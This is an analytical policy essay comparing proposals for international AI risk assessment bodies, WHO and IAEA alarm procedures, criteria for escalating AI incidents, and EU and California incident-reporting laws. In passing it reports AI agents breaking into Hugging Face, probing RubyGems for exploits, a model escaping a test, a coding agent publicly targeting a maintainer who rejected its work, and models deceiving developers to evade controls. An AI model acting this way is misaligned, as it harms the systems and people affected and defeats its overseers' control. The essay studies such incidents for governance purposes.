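Suleyman and colleagues proposed a body that would cover only safety and security and leave other topics to other bodies. A narrow body can hire specialists and finish quickly, but it can also look like a project of the few countries that build frontier models. Pouget and colleagues noted that many governments, including those of poorer countries, China and France, care more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme risks. If those governments ignore a report, its findings may not lead to much international action.

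A body with a broad scope can offer national leaders more, but it has fewer experts for each subject. The UN Panel's first report covered seven domains, from economics to child safety and culture, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel has 40 members, fewer than six per domain, and all of them have other jobs. Morse and colleagues proposed 75 to 100 people for four areas, with working groups meeting every two weeks.

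A broader scope also means more disputes that can delay a report. A government that objects to a paragraph about jobs could hold up the chapter on biological weapons. Separate working groups that publish on their own schedules reduce this problem and make it clearer who should examine an urgent finding. Under the Oxford proposal, the group on capabilities and risks would do this, and would also suggest thresholds for judging when a capability has become dangerous.

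### Published evidence or confidential data as well

AI companies have information about their models that no published study contains. Industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and universities produced 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, so companies now also have much of the expertise needed to interpret this information.

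Suleyman and colleagues wanted a panel that protected trade secrets well enough for all the major companies to feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. Two of them ran such companies, so they knew what protections companies would want but also had a stake in the panel's rules. Pouget and colleagues preferred to have trusted intermediaries pass on filtered data.

Morse and colleagues would bring in people from industry as well as data. Their main committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, but each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. A separate industry council would comment on the draft and could add a footnote if all its members agreed. Companies would have little power over the text, since any of them could veto a competitor's footnote, but they would see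 criticism of their products before the public did.

There is a good argument for pooling what companies and governments know. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the UN Panel's observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Jackson and colleagues report support for sharing a risk model's general insights widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. Workshop participants also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to report problems directly to their regulator.

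An assessment body could base its public assessments on published evidence and still accept confidential material for urgent warnings. Readers can't check secret data, but that matters less when a warning goes to a few officials, some of whom may have clearance to see the data. The Panel's September brief didn't need confidential material. It described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, as dpa-AFX reported, and METR had published the same figures in August. Investigators had published those figures because a breach had already happened, but a company that finds a dangerous ability in a test may publish nothing.

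### Findings only or policy options too

None of the four proposals would let the body tell governments what to do, but they differ in how close it may come to doing so. Suleyman and colleagues would have it track policy solutions as well as technical ones, and Bommasani wants scientists to settle technical questions that laws already depend on.

One such question is which models a law should cover. Many laws and proposals decide this by the amount of computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scientists can estimate how many models each limit would cover and how well computation predicts dangerous abilities. But the choice also depends on how many harmless models a government is willing to burden, and scientists have no special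 authority on that.

Ministers get more use from a report on the likely effects of several options than from a bare finding. The ozone treaty's technology panel did something similar when it told governments how quickly industries could give up harmful chemicals. But the experts' preferences can influence which options they include. If a body compares three ways of restricting a model and omits the option of not restricting it, the body has in effect recommended restriction.

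Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI security institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. A finding would then lead directly to action, but companies would have reason to fight it, and governments would have a strong reason to influence the scientists. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a milder option, an independent body that would judge answers about who controls frontier AI and publish its verdicts, but couldn't enforce them. A good answer would have to include a named person, a date and a number, along with either proof that someone had exercised or independently tested a way to stop the system, or an admission that nobody had.

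### Alerts from a body that may not recommend policy

A body that is barred from recommending policy can still send alerts, because an alert can consist entirely of factual claims. For example, the body could write, "We are fairly confident that this model can break into hospital networks without help, and its developer plans to release it on Friday." The recipient would still have to decide whether to delay the release, warn the hospitals, ask for a second test, or accept the risk.

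Deciding whether a finding justifies interrupting a minister involves a value judgement, because it means weighing the harm of a missed warning against the harm of a false one. Governments can make most of that judgement themselves by agreeing in advance on the conditions that trigger a warning. The experts then only have to decide whether those conditions have been met.

An alert can also rest on weaker evidence than an assessment. Jackson and colleagues argue that the evidence a risk estimate needs depends on its use. Enforcing a threshold may call for cautious assumptions and an upper bound, whereas a lower bound may be enough to choose which defences to improve. So the same experts could tell the public that a catastrophe is unlikely and tell a government that they can't rule it out, without contradicting themselves. They should say which kind of estimate they are giving, or an official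 who compares the two messages may conclude that one was dishonest.

The distinction becomes hard to keep when only one response could work in time. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, so a minister warned of an imminent release will hear a request to stop it, however neutrally the experts phrase the warning. The choice of recipient can have the same effect, for instance if the alert goes only to an agency whose one relevant power is to block releases.

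An assessment body can also slip from findings into advice through its wording. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel's September brief listed findings about failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The brief then said the incident "illustrates why several layers of safeguards need to be combined", which is advice. Few governments would object to that advice, but objections would be much stronger if the same phrasing appeared in a sentence about pausing a company's training runs.

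### A permanent host or a temporary one

A temporary host can start quickly and experiment. Britain launched the International AI Safety Report with an initial mandate of one year and set the procedures itself, which avoided a long negotiation but gave other countries little say. A permanent host can offer stable staff and money, and government officials learn whom to call. This familiarity matters more for alerts than for reports, because an urgent message has to come from a source officials already know.

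Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for their yearly report. "Robustness" here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI security institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

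The institutes have technical staff and close links with companies, but the network had few members, most of them rich countries on good terms with each other. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long produced yearly expert reports, but it usually needs its members' consensus, and China isn't a member. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is the most independent and has members all over the world. But it relies on project funding and might have less influence with companies than a government body.

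Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial and relative, and at least one now looks wrong. They expected few dramatic disagreements in a small network focused on technical work. But in September 2026 the White House asked that new models be kept from the British institute, the network's coordinator. A robust host is supposed to withstand this kind of political interference.

As a result, the Science Council looks like a somewhat better host, at least for a body that mainly reviews published research. It has sponsored a scientific committee on Antarctica whose members have done respected work on climate change there. But governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002, so a host that keeps its distance from governments may also have trouble getting them to act.

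NeurIPS would have a different weakness, its ties to the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the industry for funding and that many attendees work for AI companies. He thinks it could manage these ties with rules like its existing conflict-of-interest rules for peer review. Such rules can stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's paper, but they would do less about the interest a whole profession shares in how governments regulate it.

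### The 2024 plan and what the UN created

The UN adopted the broad scope of the two-report plan but rejected its main feature, a text that governments help to write. The first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, proposed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and a separate committee of 20 experts. Morse and colleagues wanted to give the 40 seats to member states. By July, a draft (United Nations, 2025) proposed a single panel of 40 people serving in a personal capacity, and the final version kept that panel.

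Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which they thought might dilute the material on AI's risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Their concern about dilution looks mistaken so far, since the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control.

The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported, and to the idea of ceding authority to international bodies. But it left the IPCC even though its delegates there could negotiate every line of a summary, so a right of approval would probably not have won it over. Approval might have mattered more to smaller countries, whose officials would have had to study the text to negotiate it.

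The UN Panel also publishes every year, whereas the plan gave the UN a cycle of several years. The world now has two fairly quick assessments controlled by scientists, instead of one quick report and one slow, negotiated one. Pouget and colleagues wanted a formal agreement under which the UN would request the yearly report and use it in its own work. In practice, the people who serve on both efforts are the main link between them.

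## How health and nuclear agencies raise an international alarm

For decades, health and nuclear agencies have had written procedures for urgent findings, but neither of the two AI assessments has one. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency over a disease outbreak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, passes on warnings of reactor accidents and can report a government to the UN Security Council for hiding nuclear material. These systems have often been slow, and their records show fairly clearly where the delays arose.

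### What a government has to report

The International Health Regulations are binding rules with 197 parties, including almost every country. The present version dates from 2005. Each government must name an office, the National Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a worrying outbreak in their own country, they work through a test:

1. They check a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The government must report even a single case.

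2. For any other event that might matter internationally, they answer four questions. Outbreaks of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and a few other diseases always go to this stage, because these diseases have spread quickly across borders before.

3. If they answer yes to at least two of the four questions, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

According to PAHO's *Risk assessment*, a guide from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, officials have to decide whether the event has serious consequences for public health, whether it is out of the ordinary, whether there is a real danger of it spreading abroad, and whether there is a real danger of other countries limiting travel or trade in response.

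A government can answer yes to two of these questions without knowing what is making people ill. For example, an unexplained cluster of pneumonia is unusual, and neighbouring countries may well react by restricting travel. Amendments in 2024 explicitly require governments to put clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause through the test, according to the marked-up text from the Council of the European Union.

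The weak point is that the 24 hours begin only when officials have made their assessment. National authorities are supposed to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, so the WHO should hear within about three days. But a government that is still gathering information hasn't missed the deadline. Under the Regulations, it "should" keep the WHO advised in the meantime, which is weaker than the "shall" that applies to a notification.

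### When a government says nothing

A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism, so the Regulations also let the WHO use news reports, messages from scientists and information from other governments. The WHO must first ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. The WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the country refuses this offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share its information with other governments, even without the country's consent.

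Other governments that find infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad must also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

The WHO gives more protection to information that a government volunteers. It normally doesn't share this information with other countries unless, for example, the disease is confirmed to be spreading internationally or the affected country can't contain it. This gives governments a reason to report early, but it also means other countries sometimes find out late.

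### Who declares an emergency

The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government first, but the process continues if they can't agree within 48 hours.

An Emergency Committee then gives advice. The Director-General picks its members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be nominated by the affected country. That country may put its case to the committee but can't have the meeting postponed to do so.

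The Director-General can overrule the committee. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although nine members opposed the declaration and six supported it.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers. Governments don't have to follow them. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, which can happen repeatedly. The emergency the WHO declared over polio in 2014 was still in force more than ten years later, when probably few ministers still thought of it as an alarm.

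### COVID-19 from the first signal to the declaration

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is the fullest account of the COVID-19 alarm. The WHO's Director-General appointed the panel after member states asked for an impartial review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
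| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | The WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and Chinese officials describe 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
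| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and is split; Wuhan goes into lockdown on the 23rd |
| 30 January | The committee recommends an emergency and the Director-General declares one, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

A Chinese business publication reported one of the Wuhan notices the next morning, and the news reached the WHO by three routes within hours. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. A machine translation appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks, where the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan authority describing 27 cases. None of these was a notification from China's National Focal Point, so on the first day the WHO already needed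 the rule that lets it use unofficial sources.

The process then slowed. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no sequence became public until nine days later. The WHO's first mission to Wuhan took place on 20 and 21 January, about three weeks after the first signal.

When the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, because they could recommend only the full alarm or nothing. The committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again a week later, after the Director-General had returned from China.

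### What the 2021 review concluded

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting on 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It also argued that the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. The WHO had warned that this was possible, but followed its usual practice of advising on the balance of existing evidence. By the time there is enough evidence that a new respiratory virus spreads between people, many have already caught it.

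The review criticized what came next more harshly. Most governments did little until March, and the review called February 2020 "a lost month". It concluded that governments delayed because they did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain.

I think the second failure was more important because it lasted longer. Forty-one days passed between the declaration and the WHO's use of the word "pandemic". If governments ignored the strongest alarm available on 30 January, many of them would probably have ignored it on 22 January too. A declaration also had to pass through each country's own institutions, such as the scientific committees that advised the British government.

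Some countries acted early, including South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The review compared 28 countries and found that those with early, comprehensive responses fared much better than those that waited. It credited the 2003 SARS epidemic, after which governments in the worst-affected parts of Asia had set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. The comparison can't separate the effect of those plans from other differences between countries, and the reviewers already knew the outcomes when they made it. Still, it suggests that an alarm works best when governments have already decided how to respond.

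### The level that governments added in 2024

The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares through the same process. It applies to a communicable disease that needs rapid international action involving whole governments and that meets, or is at high risk of meeting, three further conditions: it has spread widely across countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, and causes substantial social or economic disruption.

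This could help with the problem of February 2020, when many people didn't realise that the WHO had already issued its highest alert. It doesn't address the fact that in January the WHO had no lower level of alert to issue. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that fell short of an emergency but still needed advice from the WHO.

Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they first needed parliamentary approval, and they are expected to withdraw their rejections once they have it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have had political reasons.

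The American position is the oddest, because the United States started the process that led to the amendments (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). Two US cabinet members later wrote that the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right" to determine health policy, according to 9colonne's *WHO*. The text offers little support for this, since the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding and the Regulations affirm each state's right to make its own health laws. But governments can still distrust an alarm that they are free to ignore. It is unclear what will happen in countries that haven't accepted the new "pandemic emergency" level if the Director-General declares one.

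### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It applies to accidents that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety.

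The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, available from Bulgaria's nuclear regulator (BNRA), covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, shipments of nuclear fuel, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify states that "are or may be physically affected", either directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the message on. The convention sets no list of questions to answer first and no deadline in hours. States may also report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they don't have to.

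The convention doesn't give the IAEA a procedure for declaring an accident that the responsible country denies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. French and German experts calculated that it had probably come from the southern Urals, in Russia. The Russian authorities denied that there had been an accident, no other country took responsibility, and outsiders couldn't make anyone explain the release. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the lack of an explanation had no serious consequences there.

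### The seven-level event scale

The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a scale in 1990 to help officials tell the public how severe a nuclear event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7.

The scale also covers near misses. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation, but it rates as level 3 because it disabled safety systems.

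The country where the event happens normally chooses the rating, which doesn't trigger a notification. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011 and raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. A government that waited for the final rating before protecting its citizens would have waited a month. The scale is useful for public communication, but a provisional number can make a developing accident look better understood than it is.

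### Reporting a state to the Security Council

The IAEA has a separate procedure for governments that break their agreements on nuclear material. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and let IAEA inspectors check what they declare. If the inspectors find a breach, the agency's Director General reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote, and the state has no veto. Under the agency's statute, the Board then reports the finding to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

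North Korea's case shows that this route can bring a problem to the Security Council but can't guarantee that the Council will stop it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. North Korea refused them access to two further sites, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

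The inspectors' evidence proved reliable, and the Board acted within weeks of the refusal. The delay came from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision. The Board can also delay, as it did when it found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited until February 2006 to report it to the Council while diplomats kept negotiating.

### Who speaks, who decides and what follows

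| | Disease outbreaks | Nuclear accidents | Hidden nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | The affected government, within 24 hours of its assessment | The responsible government, "forthwith" | The inspectors, to the Director General, who must tell the Board |
| Who may speak without the state's consent | The WHO and other governments | Any government that detects the radiation | The IAEA |
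| Who decides | The WHO's Director-General, after expert advice | Each threatened country, for itself | The Board by majority vote, then the Security Council |
| What follows automatically | Non-binding recommendations | The IAEA passes on the warning | A report to the Security Council, which may do nothing |

None of these alarms forces another government to protect anyone. But the rules for raising them set out in advance who must talk to whom and, for outbreaks and hidden nuclear material, who makes the official judgement. The UN's AI Panel has no equivalent to any of the procedures in the table.

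### Would this work for AI?

The most serious objection is that other countries can't detect a dangerous AI capability the way they detect an outbreak or a radiation leak. Any competent laboratory can sequence a virus from a sick traveller, and radiation sets off detectors in other countries. But if a model on a company's servers becomes able to design a pathogen, no physical trace crosses the border. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments can't coordinate responses to threats they can't see.

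Outsiders can detect some problems themselves. They can test models with public weights, and the victim of an attack can disclose it, as Hugging Face did. Chatham House suggests that third parties could also watch for unusual patterns through companies' public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets. This monitoring would miss models that a company uses only internally.

Supporters of an AI alarm can reply that legal duties also created much of the evidence in the older fields. Doctors report infectious diseases partly because national laws require it, as Britain's have since the nineteenth century. International rules also matter. The first International Health Regulations, in 1969, covered six diseases, and later amendments cut these to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). China therefore had no duty under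 the Regulations to report SARS when it appeared in the south of the country in November 2002, and the WHO received no official report until the following February.

Nuclear material is a better example for this argument. A country can separate plutonium inside a building without its neighbours knowing how much it has made. Inspectors could contradict North Korea's account because an agreement let them enter and take samples. A dangerous model in a data centre is hidden in much the same way, and governments could give inspectors a right to test it.

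COVID-19 suggests that a duty to report may not be enough on its own. China was bound by the 2005 rules in December 2019, yet the WHO first learned of the outbreak from an email, a website and a city's public bulletin. The rules did give the WHO the right to demand an answer within 24 hours. For AI, this suggests pairing any duty on companies to report with a way to detect those that stay silent, such as inspections or legal protection for employees who report a danger.

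Governments can comply with the health rules because their own laws already bind doctors and laboratories. A treaty that required governments to report dangerous AI findings would achieve little where companies could withhold those findings, so national law would have to come first. Gomez and colleagues, who model a short list of AI triggers on the health rules' always-notify list, also note that nobody can apply a threshold that depends on data no one holds. For example, a developer might see its model help someone with a weapon but never see the resulting harm, which would happen outside its systems.

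AI would also expose a gap in the older systems. They usually apply once something has gone wrong, whereas a finding about an AI model may come from a test that went as planned. The older systems do cover some dangers that haven't yet caused harm. Under the health rules, an "event" includes an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease, and the nuclear convention covers accidents that might release radiation across a border.

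The closest parallel in health is a pair of laboratory experiments from 2011, in which two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists and officials argued for months over whether to publish the methods. They did so through an American biosecurity board and a specially convened WHO meeting rather than the four-question test, which had no obvious place for a finding that something dangerous was possible.

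Finally, an AI alarm would need a clearer plan for what happens after it is raised. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start automatically under conditions fixed in advance, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Governments could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system's operation. Such powers would make it harder for governments to wait and see, as most did in February 2020. They would also make a false alarm more disruptive, so the people responsible for raising it might hesitate even longer than the WHO's committee did in January 2020, when its alarm would not have compelled anyone to act.

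## Deciding which AI findings to escalate

Someone has to decide which AI events and test results warrant an alarm. Gomez and colleagues have proposed detailed criteria for incidents, and two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, already require developers to report some of them. Neither the criteria nor the laws deal well with test findings, which need a rule that accounts for how unsure the experts are and the consequences of a mistake.

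### Eight criteria in order

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know when an AI incident calls for an international response. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI rules and from fields such as health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in sequence:

1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor about that?

2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many do for military uses? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.

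3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of a model? Any of these is enough, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.

5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?

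6. **Spread.** Do countries need to cooperate to contain it?

7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?

8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident "escalates" if it meets the third criterion, or if the harm is at least severe and is spreading across borders. It becomes an "alert", meaning that countries should share information or offer support, if it is a revealing near miss, or if it matters to other countries but is not severe. The assessor discards all other incidents.

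The attacker's intentions don't affect whether a finding is escalated, because officials rarely know them early on and intent doesn't change whether countries need to cooperate. Novelty alone is not a reason to escalate a finding.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

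| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
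| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in the data that chatbots learn from | Escalate |

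Nobody can turn these results into an accuracy score, because there is no agreed list of right answers. The same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, so they may have interpreted some doubtful cases in the framework's favour. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently and recommend exercises with more people.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign, and worst on harm that builds up from many small events. Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have counted as severe. Gomez and colleagues report that the images and the psychological harm both qualified for escalation once they grouped the individual events under the fourth criterion.

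That result is weaker than it looks. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores together. If applied strictly, the criteria would apparently have missed two of the five incidents they are supposed to have caught.

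Some of the decisions to discard cases also raise doubts. Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be the right decision in the end, but police could need weeks to search a suspect's chatbot conversations, and an assessor who discards the case on the first day may never reopen it. A "pending" outcome would help assessors return to such cases. Gomez and colleagues also discarded the school shooting because AI hadn't caused it, but the alleged failure was that a company saw signs of danger and told no one.

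### Harm that never stops

Some harms are continuous, with no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI figures showing that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Those users live in many countries, so the tests for cross-border harm are always met. If officials treat this as a trigger, they will issue constant alerts that soon become meaningless, but if they don't, a large problem will never reach anyone senior.

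Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They measure their normal losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI by watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Developers would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then have to monitor those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Only then could someone set the tolerance.

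The proposal would give officials far fewer alarms, each with more information. Its weakness is that it responds only to change from a baseline. If half a million people are already at risk when monitoring begins, that number would not trigger an alarm, and governments would have to decide separately whether it was acceptable. Developers also hold nearly all the data, so they will in effect choose their own baseline unless someone else sets it.

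### What developers must report by law

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. That duty begins in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

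The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the deadlines in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 55. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, an informal guide for companies, gives the deadlines for high-risk systems. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is the law that sets California's deadlines.

| | EU, most capable models | EU, high-risk systems | California, frontier models |
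|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The same | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Is harm required? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, except for deception |
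| Deadline | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for severe or widespread cases | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Gomez and colleagues are broadly right that both laws require reports only after harm occurs, but they quote the wrong part of SB 53 on stolen weights. The condition they quote, which includes property damage, comes from the chapter on whistleblowers. The duty to report uses a separate definition that covers only death and bodily injury, so the reporting gap is wider than they describe.

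They also point to the law's high thresholds for a "catastrophic risk", which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer that loses control of a model must report it if even one person is injured.

California's 24-hour deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life, but the theft of a model's weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. The law therefore wouldn't set any deadline for the developer if a terrorist group had stolen a model and was about to use it.

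The exception for deception is also narrow. It applies only when a model has used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

### How the European duty has worked so far

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to judge. Companies have sometimes told officials more than the law clearly required. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

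In a less encouraging case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as their own noticeboard between May and July. Independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents probed the site for security flaws. When reporters asked about the wiki in September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but wouldn't say when. The Next Web took this to be a report on the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* says OpenAI did not report that incident.

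Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Both accounts could be honest, which shows how broadly the term "serious incident" can be interpreted. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the term covers only high-risk systems.

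It is also unclear whether the law covers a company's own tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how the law applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) nevertheless concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

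The AI Office may settle some of this. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and relays lawyers' doubts about how far the Act reaches.

### Dangers that only the developer can see

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where its developer can't monitor it. If a hospital suffers an attack months later, it may not know which model the attacker used, so a law that requires both the theft and the harm may never apply. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

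Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one can see both the danger and its results.

The case for waiting until harm occurs is a reason to keep the list of early triggers short, like the one in the third criterion, rather than to have none. A court can check whether someone died or was injured, whereas "could have been dangerous" describes a great many events at a company that tests models every day. A small office that received reports of all of them might overlook the one that mattered. The theft of a frontier model's weights is rare enough to be on the list.

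### From incidents to test results

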